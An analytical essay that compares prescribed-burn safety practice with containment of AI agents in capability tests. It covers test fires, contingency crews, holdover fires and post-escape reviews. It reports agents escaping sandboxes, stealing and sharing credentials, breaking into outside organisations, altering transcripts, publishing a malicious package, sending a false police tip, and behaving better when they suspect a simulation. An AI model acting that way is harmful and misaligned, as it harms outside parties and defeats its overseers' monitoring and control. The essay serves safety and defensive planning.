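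That calculation doesn't hold if the agents can communicate, because one agent's discovery changes what the others do. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face login tokens and shared them with the rest. Multiplying the results of a small pilot by 50 or 100 would not account for that sharing.

NWCG describes a similar problem with test fires for burns lit from the air. Wind largely controls how a small test fire behaves. When aircraft light a large area almost at once, the fire's own energy can overpower the wind, and the fire can throw burning material much more readily. The test fire is then a poor guide to the full burn, even in the right fuel.

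The choice of tasks and computing budget can mislead evaluators too. Agents in the OpenAI test became more likely to use the message board as OpenAI let them reason for longer, and most of their discussions concerned tasks that no model had solved. A short pilot on easy tasks would have missed the conditions that led agents to join the board. A better pilot would give several agents the hardest tasks, the full budget and the same shared services as the main run. Fire crews often have to choose between a representative test fire and one they can easily control. Evaluators can ease this tradeoff by running a demanding pilot inside a second sandbox with no internet access.

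But an agent may behave differently if it thinks the pilot is simulated. In Anthropic's simulated version of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they believed their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world. The same doubt applies to a pilot with no harmful actions, because an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

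Evaluators could enlarge a run in stages, for example from 10 agents to 100 and then 1,000, and have people read the records before each increase. Each stage would give the agents more chances to interact while limiting how many are running if something goes wrong. On burns lasting several days, NWCG lets crews judge the existing fire instead of lighting a new test fire, but tells them to light one if they doubt that the existing fire is a good guide. Evaluators could likewise run a new pilot whenever they change the model, the tasks, the computing budget or the services that agents share.

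## Enough capacity to catch an escape

Stopping a burn or a test doesn't contain whatever has already escaped. Someone has to catch it, and at Las Dispensas the backup crews were nearly two hours away. Fire agencies have rules about how much help a burn needs and how close it should be, but the Las Dispensas planners misapplied them, mainly because of an arithmetic error.

### Holding and contingency resources

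The holding crew watches the edge, puts out spot fires and digs a line around any fire that gets across. Contingency resources are extra crews and equipment for when the holding crew isn't enough, and they can wait on site or elsewhere.

The planner has to size both for the fire that could burn outside the unit. Inside the unit, the crew often makes the fire back slowly downhill or into the wind. A fire that gets out may run with the wind instead, much faster and with longer flames. NWCG suggests stating the minimum as a rate of line building instead of a number of crews or engines. That makes sense, because an engine adds little on a burn it can't reach.

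If the contingency crews are off site, the plan must give a maximum acceptable response time. In every phase of the burn, the burn boss must check and record whether the crews are available and how long they would take to arrive. If availability falls below the minimum, the burn boss must secure the burn until replacements are found, which usually means stopping ignition and making the existing fire safe. A planner may decide that a burn needs no contingency resources, but must write down why.

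Several burns can list the same contingency crew. The local fire organisation should then assess whether the area has enough crews overall, given the fire danger and any other fires nearby. Once a crew goes to one fire, every other burn that listed it must find a replacement or stop lighting.

Sharing a crew among several burns is a compromise, since a separate crew for each would be expensive and usually idle. But a dry, windy afternoon makes escapes more likely on every burn in a district and starts wildfires too. A crew shared by three burns is therefore most likely to be busy on the day one of them needs it.

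NWCG lets the planner set the maximum response time. Its worked example allows one to two hours, so crews in Taos could have met such a limit and still arrived far too late.

### Four layers of plans

NWCG recommends a scheme called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). The table applies it to Las Dispensas and, as an illustration, to an agent test.

| Layer | Part of the burn plan | At Las Dispensas | In an agent test |
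|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Holding plan | Light slowly and watch the line | Keep the agents in the sandbox and monitor them |
| Alternate | Holding plan | Stop lighting and build a check line inside the unit | Freeze the agents and find out what happened |
| Contingency | Contingency plan | Call in crews from elsewhere | Stop every agent, cut the network and cancel credentials |
| Emergency | Wildfire declaration | Declare a wildfire and fight it as one | Treat the escape as a security breach and warn everyone at risk |

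Preparing all four in advance is meant to let people switch plans quickly when an engine breaks down or a new wildfire draws the extra crews away. NWCG also tells planners to imagine two or three things going wrong together, because "almost every major prescribed fire disaster involved multiple failures".

At Las Dispensas, the layers of containment relied on the same people. Alpha's holding crew left its own side to help Bravo with a spot fire, and the holding boss who was looking for a place to build the check line was also responsible for catching new spot fires. The burn had a primary plan and an alternate, but not enough people to carry out both at once.

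### The Las Dispensas calculation

The planners used BehavePlus, a program that predicts how a fire will burn in a given type of fuel. The fastest fire it predicted moved forward at 22.8 chains (about 1,505 feet) an hour. They concluded that the crew had to build fireline faster than this, which would take at least 18 people at the standard work rates in a field guide.

BehavePlus also has a module called CONTAIN, which estimates whether a crew can surround a fire. According to the U.S. Forest Service reviewers, CONTAIN's results showed that crews would have to build at least 48 chains (3,168 feet) of fireline an hour even under the most optimistic assumptions, more than twice the planners' figure.

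The difference arises because the 22.8 chains measure how fast the front moves forward, but a crew has to build line along both flanks. If the front of a long, thin fire advances 1,505 feet in an hour, each flank grows by about the same amount, and the crew needs roughly 3,010 feet of new line just to keep up. It needs a little more because the flanks bulge outwards, and more again to contain whatever burned before the crew started. A crew that only matched the planners' figure would have fallen more than 1,600 feet further behind every hour.

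The paperwork hid this mistake. According to the complexity analysis, the figure of 18 people came partly from CONTAIN runs, but the reviewers found that nobody had done any. The technical reviewer hadn't noticed that the results were missing. Since the national standard doesn't require planners to use CONTAIN, the plan still complied with policy.

The planners had also counted some of the 18 as engine crews. The engines couldn't reach much of the unit, so their crews worked as hand crews. Having 31 people on the day helped, but the small water vehicle was empty by about 16:15.

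Even 48 chains an hour was probably too low. The planners had left out grass, which spread after thinning opened up the canopy, and the debris from fire line work. The U.S. Forest Service reviewers compared the fuels in a 25-mile-per-hour wind, the highest the plan allowed. Fire spread at about 20 chains an hour in the fastest of the planners' fuels, 36 in the debris and 114 in the grass. Doubling the grass figure to cover both flanks gives 228 chains, or nearly three miles, of line an hour. The forecast wind on 6 April was only 10 to 15 miles per hour, with gusts to 25, so a grass fire that day would probably have spread more slowly.

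The calculation also assumes a single fire, but by 16:06 the crew had about a dozen spot fires. Probably no crew the district could realistically have assembled would have caught them all in such heavy fuel. If the planners had done the calculation properly, the most useful result might have been a decision to burn only in milder conditions.

### The time available

Contingency resources can work only if the following is true:

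*detection time + decision time + response time < time the hazard needs to reach something of value*

For a fire, the deadline can come even sooner, because the fire may outgrow the responders before it reaches a house or a reservoir.

At Las Dispensas, the crew detected the spot fires quickly and had seen several by 15:55. The burn boss asked for contingency crews at 16:06 and raised the need again at 16:21, and dispatch acknowledged the request at 16:25. By 16:30, 35 minutes after these spot fires were first reported, the fire was running through the treetops. The contingency crews would have needed nearly two hours just to drive there.

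A faster decision at 15:55 couldn't have closed that gap. The crews would have needed to be much closer, or the burn boss would have needed to call them much earlier. If he or she had called at 14:26, when the crew on site found the first serious spot fire, they could have arrived at about 16:20, just as the people on site were withdrawing. The U.S. Forest Service reviewers recommended having contingency resources, such as helicopters, in place during burning.

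A planner can also calculate the maximum response time by subtracting detection and decision time from the time available. NWCG requires planners to state a response time but doesn't tell them to derive it this way, so they can easily just write down how long crews would take to arrive from wherever they already are.

### How OpenAI's response compares

In the July test, agents first reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. The company therefore had about 76 hours to notice the escape, decide what to do and stop it before the agents took that data. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the first connection, so detection alone took more than three times as long as the company had for the whole response.

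OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If the team had then taken about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, as it did on 19 July, it would have begun more than 18 hours before the breach.

But a shutdown takes time to finish once it has started. In July, OpenAI didn't fully block ExploitGym from running until the day after the alert, between 12 and 36 hours later. At the slower end of that range, the agents could have reached Hugging Face before the block was in place. Earlier detection would probably have been enough, but only if the shutdown was also reasonably quick.

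The estimate also covers only Hugging Face. Agents ran their first commands in the Modal customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before they got the Hugging Face data. A warning a day before the Hugging Face breach would have come too late for that customer. Evaluators should therefore measure how much time they have before agents could harm any outsider, since the first one harmed may not be the one harmed most.

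On 19 July, detection was much better, but the rest of the response was too slow. Agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and responders began stopping the runs nearly three hours later. The company's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing. That would have left them about two hours to protect the secrets.

Agents can do a lot of damage in the time a fire crew might take to arrive. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July. Within two hours they had collected credentials for its cloud accounts. Within five hours they also had a private key to its code repositories, a key to its internal network and a working login for its messaging system. This was Saturday morning and early afternoon in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so an on-call rota that covered only office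 hours would have missed all of it.

### Contingency resources for an agent test

The most important resource is a person who is on duty whenever any agent is running and has the authority and technical access to cut the network. If that person leaves or has to deal with another incident, the run should pause until someone takes over, which is the equivalent of securing a burn.

Staff also need to be able to cancel every credential the agents might use. At OpenAI, many unrelated workloads shared one Artifactory login. Cancelling a shared login interrupts other people's work, which gives staff a reason to hesitate. Cancelling individual logins also isn't enough if agents steal the key that creates them, as they did on 13 July, so the contingency plan has to include replacing that key.

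Outside organisations may have to help contain an escape. Hugging Face in effect served as the contingency crew without being called. It had already stopped the activity on its systems and begun containing the damage when OpenAI's teams got in touch. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the agents' time inside its infrastructure at about two and a half days. If OpenAI had warned Hugging Face on 10 July, when an agent shared the stolen login tokens, Hugging Face could have cancelled them before the agents got in.

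The agents chose Hugging Face because it might host material related to their test, a reason evaluators could have predicted. Evaluators can't arrange a security contact at every company on the internet, but before a test begins they can list the sites that host the benchmark, its datasets and the software the agents use, and find out whom to call at each one.

Backup tools need checking too. The commercial AI models that refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack were much like the crews in Taos, which existed but weren't available. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded that a team can't count on controls that someone else operates. Evaluators could test beforehand whether a model will help by giving it a sample attack log.

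Simultaneous tests shouldn't rely on the same responders. This matters most when the tests share infrastructure, because one flaw can cause escapes in several. On 19 July, agents in separate OpenAI evaluation runs were attacking the company's research computers. A laboratory that can't afford separate responders could apply the fire rule by pausing its other tests as soon as one needs help.

OpenAI's August plan covers some of these resources:

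| Resource | What OpenAI says it has |
|---|---|
| Someone who can stop a run | Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts, with power to end the experiment |
| A fast way to stop every affected run | In development, along with automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page |
| Credentials that staff can cancel | Staff cancelled agents' credentials in July and removed the shared Artifactory login from new work |
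| Contacts at likely third parties | Clearer responsibility for notifying affected organisations, but no standing list of contacts |
| Responders reserved for each test | No rule in the plan |

Anthropic's automatic shutdown and the live monitoring planned at the UK's AI Security Institute should speed up detection and response during a test. If an agent has already entered another organisation's systems, someone still needs to phone that organisation.

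### When one cause defeats several barriers

Evaluators can rely less on a quick response by putting more barriers between the agents and the outside world. But several barriers can protect much less than they seem to.

Suppose a test has a sandbox, a network filter and an automatic shutdown, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

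Now suppose a single event, such as the theft of an administrator's login, would disable all three, and that it happens in 2 per cent of tests. In the other 98 per cent, the one-in-a-thousand risk still applies. The total risk is 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001), or about 2.1 per cent. That is 21 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

The next table shows what happens if the evaluators try to improve containment, assuming that the common cause would also defeat any barrier they add.

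| Set-up | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 0.10% |
| The same three, with a 2% common cause | 2.10% |
| Add a fourth barrier | 2.01% |
| Keep three, but halve each one's failure rate | 2.01% |
| Keep the original three, but halve the common cause to 1% | 1.10% |
| Keep the original three, but cut the common cause to 0.1% | 0.20% |

Adding a fourth barrier hardly helps, and neither does making each of the three twice as reliable. Halving the probability of the common cause almost halves the total probability of failure. The numbers are only illustrative, and real evaluators would struggle to estimate the probability of a common cause accurately, but they should look for one before they spend money on another barrier.

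At least two problems at Las Dispensas each made an escape both more likely and harder to contain. The planners misjudged the fuel, so they underestimated the crews they needed for both holding and contingency. The drought also made spot fires more likely and harder to put out. NWCG warns that a poor prescription can weaken the ignition, holding and contingency plans that depend on it.

At OpenAI, the separation between agents and the block on internet access both failed because of Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents could leave messages there without breaking in, because the permissions for installing software were enough. The secrets agents read on 19 July included the monitoring tool's credentials, which might have let them interfere with detection as well.

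OpenAI is adding separate network controls around each high-risk sandbox and around the wider cluster, and is trying to prevent agents from changing their own network boundaries. Agents would then have to get past both sets of controls, as long as the two are independent. If one administrator's login can reconfigure both, an agent that steals it faces only one barrier.

OpenAI also warns that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can accidentally open gaps, so barriers that were independent when someone approved the test may no longer be independent when it runs.

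Evaluators can check for this by listing every shared service, credential and person the barriers depend on, and noting which barriers would fail if each one failed. Anything whose failure would disable two or more barriers needs fixing or a separate backup. Evaluators can then switch off one barrier, with no dangerous agent running, and see whether the others still block a harmless escape attempt.

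People belong on that list too. If the same on-call team judges every alert and controls every shutdown, one wrong judgement can cause both the monitoring and the response to fail, as it did on 27 June. A second person outside that team, with a separate login and the power to stop the run, would make that less likely.

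## Escapes found weeks or months later

A fast response helps only once someone has noticed the escape. The Calf Canyon fire, which merged with the Hermits Peak fire in April 2022, came from piles of wood that crews had finished burning in January. Anthropic found one of its own escapes about seven months after it happened.

### The piles in Gallinas Canyon

The ranger district that lit Las Dispensas had spent part of that winter burning piles of cut wood in Gallinas Canyon, 17 miles west of Las Vegas. *Gallinas Canyon WUI Prescribed Pile Burn* (2022), a page on InciWeb, the government's public website for fire incidents, gives 11 January as the second day of burning. The crews worked over several days in varying amounts of snow, according to the summary of the *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022*. Wildfire Today (2022) reported that they had covered 266 of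 the unit's 374 acres when they planned another round for as early as 27 January. The burn ended on 29 January.

Snow keeps fire from creeping between piles, and crews often count on winter to finish putting the piles out. But the wood at the bottom of these thick piles and the roots beneath it can smoulder for weeks under ash that traps the heat. Firefighters call this a holdover or sleeper fire. NM Fire Info's *Fire Investigators Determine Cause of Calf Canyon Fire* (2022) reports that the holdover fire in Gallinas Canyon lay dormant under the surface through three snowfalls.

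On 9 April, 70 days after the burn ended, someone reported smoke. Crews built a line around 1.5 acres and watched for heat or flames near its edge for the next couple of days. On 19 April the fire escaped the line, and by early on 21 April it covered about 220 acres. The next day a weather station near Las Vegas recorded sustained winds of 40 to 50 miles per hour, gusts of up to 67 and humidity as low as 6 per cent. The fire ran for miles and merged with the Hermits Peak fire, which crews had almost contained.

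The Forest Service said that the fire had "reignited" on 19 April. Wildfire Today (2022) called the word misleading because nobody had ever completely put the piles out. The word does suggest a new event, but the problem was more likely unfinished work on the original burn.

Wildfire Today reviewed the records of aircraft that mapped the Hermits Peak fire with heat sensors on most nights. On 8 April, the evening before the smoke report, an analyst noted heat at the pile site, about four miles from the main fire. The records also show heat there on 10 and 11 April, but analysts recorded none from the next five flights, between 13 and 18 April.

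Wildfire Today couldn't establish whether the five flights that found no heat had covered the pile site every night, or whether the analyst was looking for small heat sources that far from the main fire. Five flights that each had an even, independent chance of missing a small patch of heat would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes every flight mapped the site, and if none did, they gave no evidence about whether it was still hot.

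Early on 20 April, the analyst mapped intense heat at two places on the pile site. Embers may have started a spot fire about 0.4 miles ahead, or a second group of piles may have begun to spread by itself. In the second case, even a perfect line around the original 1.5 acres would not have contained the fire, because the unit had live heat elsewhere.

The Cerro Pelado fire started near Los Alamos and Jemez Springs on 22 April 2022, the day of the strong winds. The Forest Service did not announce until July 2023 that it was also a holdover, from a burn called Pinos West Piles. According to KOB's *Forest Service*, a local television report, the fire had smouldered under wet snow with no visible smoke or heat. It burned more than 45,000 acres and destroyed ten buildings.

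### Mop-up, patrol and declaring a fire out

In mop-up, a crew usually starts at the line and works inwards. They dig out smouldering roots and stumps, break up logs, and mix hot material with water and soil. They then cold-trail, feeling the ground with a bare hand for remaining heat. Later, someone returns to patrol for smoke, especially when the weather turns hot or windy.

Federal fire agencies have found that a significant number of wildfire declarations come in this phase, after crews finish lighting the fire. One likely reason is that the prescription limits the weather in which a crew may light the fire, but buried heat remains through whatever weather follows. No crew would have lit those piles in a 67-mile-per-hour gust, but a gust that strong hit them in April.

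Thorough mop-up is also slow, and a large burn can have hundreds of piles. Readers who commented on the Wildfire Today article, several of whom described working in fire or forestry, remembered different practices. One recalled crews in California digging a line around every pile, but had never seen this in other regions, where people relied on winter to put the piles out. Another said they had burned about 2,000 acres of piles a year for a Californian timber company. This went well after heavy snow, but as drought took effect, staff had to assess every unit for mop-up with a bulldozer or a water truck. The company has since stopped burning altogether. These recollections are unverified, but they suggest that relying on snow was an ordinary practice, not limited to one district in New Mexico.

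Crews must contain a wildfire and then control it before anyone can declare it out (InciWeb, 2022), and each term expresses more confidence than the last. A contained fire has a line around it that should stop it spreading. In a controlled fire, crews have also dealt with the heat that threatens the line, so it should hold in any conditions they can foresee. When the merged fire reached full containment on 21 August, managers had watched its perimeter for a month and heavy monsoon rain had helped. They were highly confident that no heat sources remained, but they still hadn't declared it out.

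Crews watched the 1.5-acre fire closely for a couple of days in April, during a dry spring. That might have justified calling the fire contained, but it gave them much weaker grounds for believing the line would hold in a windstorm. Crews were also busy with the Hermits Peak fire a few miles away, which probably made a small, quiet fire easy to neglect.

The burn boss stays responsible throughout mop-up and patrol. This matters most in the weeks when nothing seems to be happening and everyone has other work.

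Since Cerro Pelado, the Forest Service's Southwestern Region has monitored pile burns with handheld thermal devices and drones, according to Michiko Martin, the regional forester. These tools should find heat that produces no visible smoke, but a thermal camera measures surface temperature, and snow or deep ash can hide a hot layer underneath. An inspection after the snow melts and before the spring winds would therefore be more useful than several in midwinter.

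### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Anthropic began looking for old escapes on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day it had identified the three break-ins at real organisations. The earliest dated from April. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

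A search that took about a day found cases that had been in the records for roughly three months or more. Anthropic could have run that search every week instead of waiting for bad news from another laboratory.

Its earlier practice of reviewing only a sample of transcripts afterwards was poorly suited to finding rare events. The search covered 141,006 runs, of which six contained a break-in. If reviewers had read a random 1 per cent of those transcripts and recognised any break-in they saw, they would have had about a 6 per cent chance of finding at least one. Reading 10 per cent would have raised the chance to about 47 per cent.

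Anthropic explained in September that the AI agent it relied on for the July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August because they were gathering records for METR's independent investigation. The transcripts included the January escape, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task.

A clear result from the July search applied only to the transcripts it covered, just as a clear flight applied only to the piles it covered. Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents set to work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known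 incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again was a good check on the method, but the sample is small. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a search that finds only 47 per cent of such incidents could still have found all four. All four also came from the same kind of test by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incident. Evaluators could learn more by planting staged escapes of many kinds in the records and counting how many the search finds. If it found all 30 planted cases in a trial, they could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 90 per cent of cases like them.

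Claude had never tried to hide what it did in these incidents, which helped the search. If agents alter transcripts, as OpenAI's did in July, a search of those transcripts could miss an escape, so evaluators should also search the outside network record.

### The October report and the Philadelphia tip

More cases emerged on 9 October, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These were milder than the break-ins, and Anthropic sorted them into four groups:

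- Claude used a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages.

Anthropic attributes most of this to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier ones. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

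The Philadelphia police had already spoken publicly about one case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the submission among the site's tip records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

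Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after it was sent. The headline of Landymore (2026), *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, fairly reflects the reaction. The department said that unsolved cases involve grieving families and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to the police.

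The harm was small, but Anthropic deserves little credit for that, because the spam label kept the tip from reaching the police long before Anthropic warned anyone. The assignment wasn't a hacking test, and little about it would have worried a planner. Fire agencies have been similarly surprised by burns rated low complexity. If laboratories search old records only for tests they considered dangerous at the time, they will miss cases like this one.

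The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it, and these delays need different remedies. In July, Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying the break-ins, so nearly all of that delay came before discovery. A routine search might have saved months in that case, but a reporting deadline would have made little difference.

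Anthropic found the October cases in a review that began in July, according to an article on a Ukrainian technology site, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). The company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. This should prevent new cases of the same kind, but it does not address whatever earlier tests left behind.

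### What closing a test would require

No AI laboratory appears to have published a standard for declaring a dangerous capability test closed. The rules that Anthropic set for its testing partners in August include no steps after the last run. Anthropic has used a closing standard for other work, though. When it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work this year, each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job.

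The run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package gives some idea of what a closing standard would have to cover. The model left behind a disposable email address, a PyPI account, three versions of the package and a collection point for stolen credentials. PyPI's security systems removed the package, but someone needed to track down the rest. Deleting the sandbox would have removed none of these, because they were all outside it.

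Leftovers can also help the next agent, as they did in both the OpenAI and the British tests.

The table separates what laboratories have done from what a closing standard could add. The rules in the last column, including the deadlines, are illustrations.

| Step | What laboratories have done | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel credentials | OpenAI cancelled its agents' credentials after the July escape. Anthropic asks partners to keep the keys to its models outside the test environment. | Within a day of the last run, replace every credential that the agents could have read, including keys that create other credentials. |
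| Remove leftovers | After the escape, OpenAI removed the administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled the repositories they had used for messages. | List every account, file and package that the agents created, inside and outside the laboratory. Remove each one or record why it remains. |
| Search the records | Anthropic searched about 481 million old transcripts and now runs after-the-fact monitoring on most internal use of agents. | Search all the test's transcripts and network records within a week, with planted cases to check the search. Repeat after 30 and 90 days. |
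| Tell affected parties | Anthropic contacted organisations three days after finding the July break-ins, and the Philadelphia police 81 days after the false tip. | Notify anyone affected within three days of finding the problem, and again if the facts change. |
| Name who is responsible | OpenAI says it has made responsibility for notifying outsiders clearer. No laboratory appears to name one person for the whole closing process. | The test lead stays responsible until someone outside the team signs the test closed, or until another named person accepts it in writing. |

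The steps could follow the order of the fire terms "contained", "controlled" and "out". A test would count as contained once staff had confirmed that every agent had stopped. Confirming this takes some care, since OpenAI found a version of its research model still running after staff had reported a complete shutdown. The test would count as controlled once the credentials no longer worked and everything left over from the test had been removed. No one could declare it out until the searches, including the repeat searches, had found nothing.

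Repeat searches are useful because people learn what to look for. In April, searchers would probably not have looked for a package published under a fictional company's instructions, but anyone who had read about that incident could look for one in August. Laboratories should therefore reopen recently closed tests when another laboratory discloses an incident, much as a burn crew should return to its piles when strong wind is forecast. They should also repeat searches on a fixed schedule, because otherwise their first warning may be a disaster at another laboratory.

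First notices will often be incomplete too. In its September account of the Opus 4.7 break-in, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A company that had checked only for stolen passwords after the first report would then have had to check for copied and deleted data as well.

The risk falls less with time after an AI test than after a burn, because smouldering wood eventually burns out, while a stolen password works until it expires or someone changes it. Evaluators can partly make up for this by giving agents only credentials that expire within a day or so, but they would still need to look for any that the agents created or stole.

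A laboratory that runs hundreds of tests a month can't have a person working full time on each test until it closes. But most of the searching can be automatic, as Anthropic's was, and one person could be responsible for many quiet tests at once, provided that every test is assigned to a named person. The laboratory would also have to keep its records long enough to search them later. Anthropic could find a January escape in August only because it still had the transcripts.

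## Reviewing an escape and starting again

After an escape, someone has to find out why it happened and decide when work can restart. Federal fire agencies have detailed rules for investigating escapes, but they have had trouble changing their behaviour in response to the findings. The ranger district that lit Las Dispensas had been through two reviews of an earlier burn on the same project in 2018.

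### The kinds of fire review

The simplest kind is the after-action review, an informal conversation that NWCG recommends after every shift on a burn. The crew discusses what they planned to do, what happened, why it happened, what they should keep doing and what they could improve.

Before ignition, the team holds a before-action review in which they imagine that the burn has already failed. They gather around a sketch or sand-table model of the burn, suggest causes of the failure, and change the plan to address them.

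A facilitated learning analysis is conducted after an unwanted outcome and relies on the people who were there. The U.S. Forest Service's *Indian Run Escaped Prescribed Fire* describes its goal as improving future burns by gathering lessons from those involved. The results can read more like a story than an audit. The agency's *Redondo Escaped Prescribed Fire Facilitated Learning Analysis* (2018), about a burn in western New Mexico, presents the escape through overlapping personal accounts.

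The declared wildfire review is compulsory whenever officials declare a burn a wildfire. Under the 2022 standard, it must analyse:

- the season, the weather and the conditions on site before the declaration
- whether the plan was consistent with agency policy
- whether the crew carried out the burn as planned
- the agency administrator's qualifications, experience and involvement
- the qualifications and experience of the key staff.

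Reviewers must also include a chronology and the lessons that participants identified. NWCG recommends an independent team of peers, preferably with members from other agencies, but doesn't require one.

The 2008 edition also required a summary of the causes of the declaration, as quoted in *Using Escaped Prescribed Fire Reviews to Improve Organizational Learning* (Black, Saveland and colleagues, 2012). Without that item, reviewers can now complete all five analyses and still not explain why the fire escaped.

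### Keeping compliance apart from lessons

NWCG recommends that reviewers clearly separate the required analysis from the lessons. One practical reason is that they can usually check compliance from documents, whereas lessons come from conversations.

The other reason is fear of blame. Black and colleagues found widespread mistrust of managers' motives for holding reviews, especially among younger firefighters. People "shut down" if they thought a review was a witch-hunt, so reviewers based their recommendations on very incomplete information. Reviewers would learn something useful if a burn boss admitted to having felt rushed, but burn bosses probably won't admit this to someone who is deciding whether they broke a rule.

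In practice, the separation can be weak. The U.S. Forest Service's *Redondo Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2018) and the Redondo learning analysis are separate documents, but the regional forester asked the same team, by letter, to handle both. A firefighter on that burn might reasonably have wondered which document an honest answer would appear in.

AI laboratories could use the same division. OpenAI's responders could explain why they let the test continue on 27 June if they trusted the person asking, and their reasons are unlikely to be in the logs.

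### The 2018 warnings

Both reviews concerned the Gallinas pile burn of autumn 2017. The U.S. Forest Service compliance review found the plan current, the burn within its prescription, the crew large enough and the staff qualified. But it also found that crews saw no need for control lines when snow was on the ground. This approach had worked in winters with normal snowfall, and crews expected it to work again, but it no longer did.

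They had some reason to doubt it. An earlier pile burn in the same watershed, Calf Creek, had become hard to control once the snow melted, and small spot fires had started on neighbouring private land.

The Santa Fe National Forest's *Gallinas Prescribed Fire FLA* (2018) describes communication and staffing problems. The burn went on so long that several burn bosses took turns, and handovers weren't always clear. Field staff didn't always understand the strategy, including why some areas had no control lines, and the professionals disagreed about whether lines were necessary at all. When the district requested more people, some of those it asked thought responding was optional. The resulting shortage was one reason for the wildfire declaration.

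Four years later, the district lit the piles that became the Calf Canyon fire. In June 2022, Randy Moore wrote that a pile burn smouldering for months through snowstorms was the type of event that had been "nearly unheard of until recently". He may be right about such a long delay, but the district already had a record in its files of the underlying weakness, which was relying on snow to finish putting out a burn.

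The U.S. Forest Service team that reviewed Las Dispensas repeated four recommendations from the 2018 analysis almost word for word, and credited it. They included strengthening the ways employees can give feedback, and having burn bosses, duty officers and line officers talk face to face about risk. The repetition suggests that nobody had confirmed that the earlier recommendations had worked. It doesn't prove that the district had ignored them, since one of the four only told burn bosses to continue a practice.

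### Faults that keep returning

The same problems appear in other places and other years.

| Fault | Earlier case | In 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Crews rely on snow to contain piles | Gallinas, 2017 | Calf Canyon |
| The test fire is in easy fuel | Humboldt-Toiyabe National Forest, Nevada, 2008. Staff afterwards advised lighting it where burning would be worst but where they could still put it out. | Las Dispensas |
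| Wind arrives after ignition ends | Redondo, 2018. Lighting stopped on 10 April, and crews couldn't secure several spot fires during an 11-hour wind event two days later. | Calf Canyon |
| Extra crews don't arrive in time | Gallinas, 2017 | Las Dispensas |

The Nevada escape burned 3,724 acres outside the project. Another of its lessons, according to Wildfire Today, was to plan the burn around normal fire behaviour but the contingency around extreme fire behaviour. The Las Dispensas planners badly underestimated the crews they would need for an escape.

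People have long compiled such lists. Deirdre Dether's 2005 report, catalogued in the Lessons Learned Center's library as *Prescribed Fire Lessons Learned*, analysed thirty escapes and near misses. Viktora (2015), in a set of slides on near misses, put communication first among eleven findings and warned that gaps in it "greatly increase the probability of failure". The U.S. Forest Service's 2022 national review team examined more than twenty years of escapes and found unrepresentative test fires, distant contingency crews, poor mop-up, late wildfire declarations and pressure to get work done. It said that underrating a burn's complexity had been a common theme for at least two decades.

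These lists don't prove that reviews are useless, because an escape that a review prevented leaves no record, and escapes remain rare. Reviewers may also find familiar faults because they know to look for them, and burns that go well may share some of the same faults. Still, reviewers in 2022 could reuse advice given to the same district in 2018, so the problem was no longer a lack of knowledge.

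### Whether reviews change practice

Black and colleagues ran the most direct study of whether agencies learn from reviews of escaped burns. Between January and July 2011, they held five two-day workshops with 67 people, from ground crews to national managers. Of these, 80 per cent had taken part in a review as members of a burn team or a review team. The researchers heard little evidence that agencies as a whole learned from the reviews.

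Individuals did learn, mostly during the escape or just after it, before any review began. Review team members also learned a lot, and several changed how they wrote burn plans. Local crews generally learned more from facilitated learning analyses than from other reviews, though not everyone agreed. Managers elsewhere found the reports less useful.

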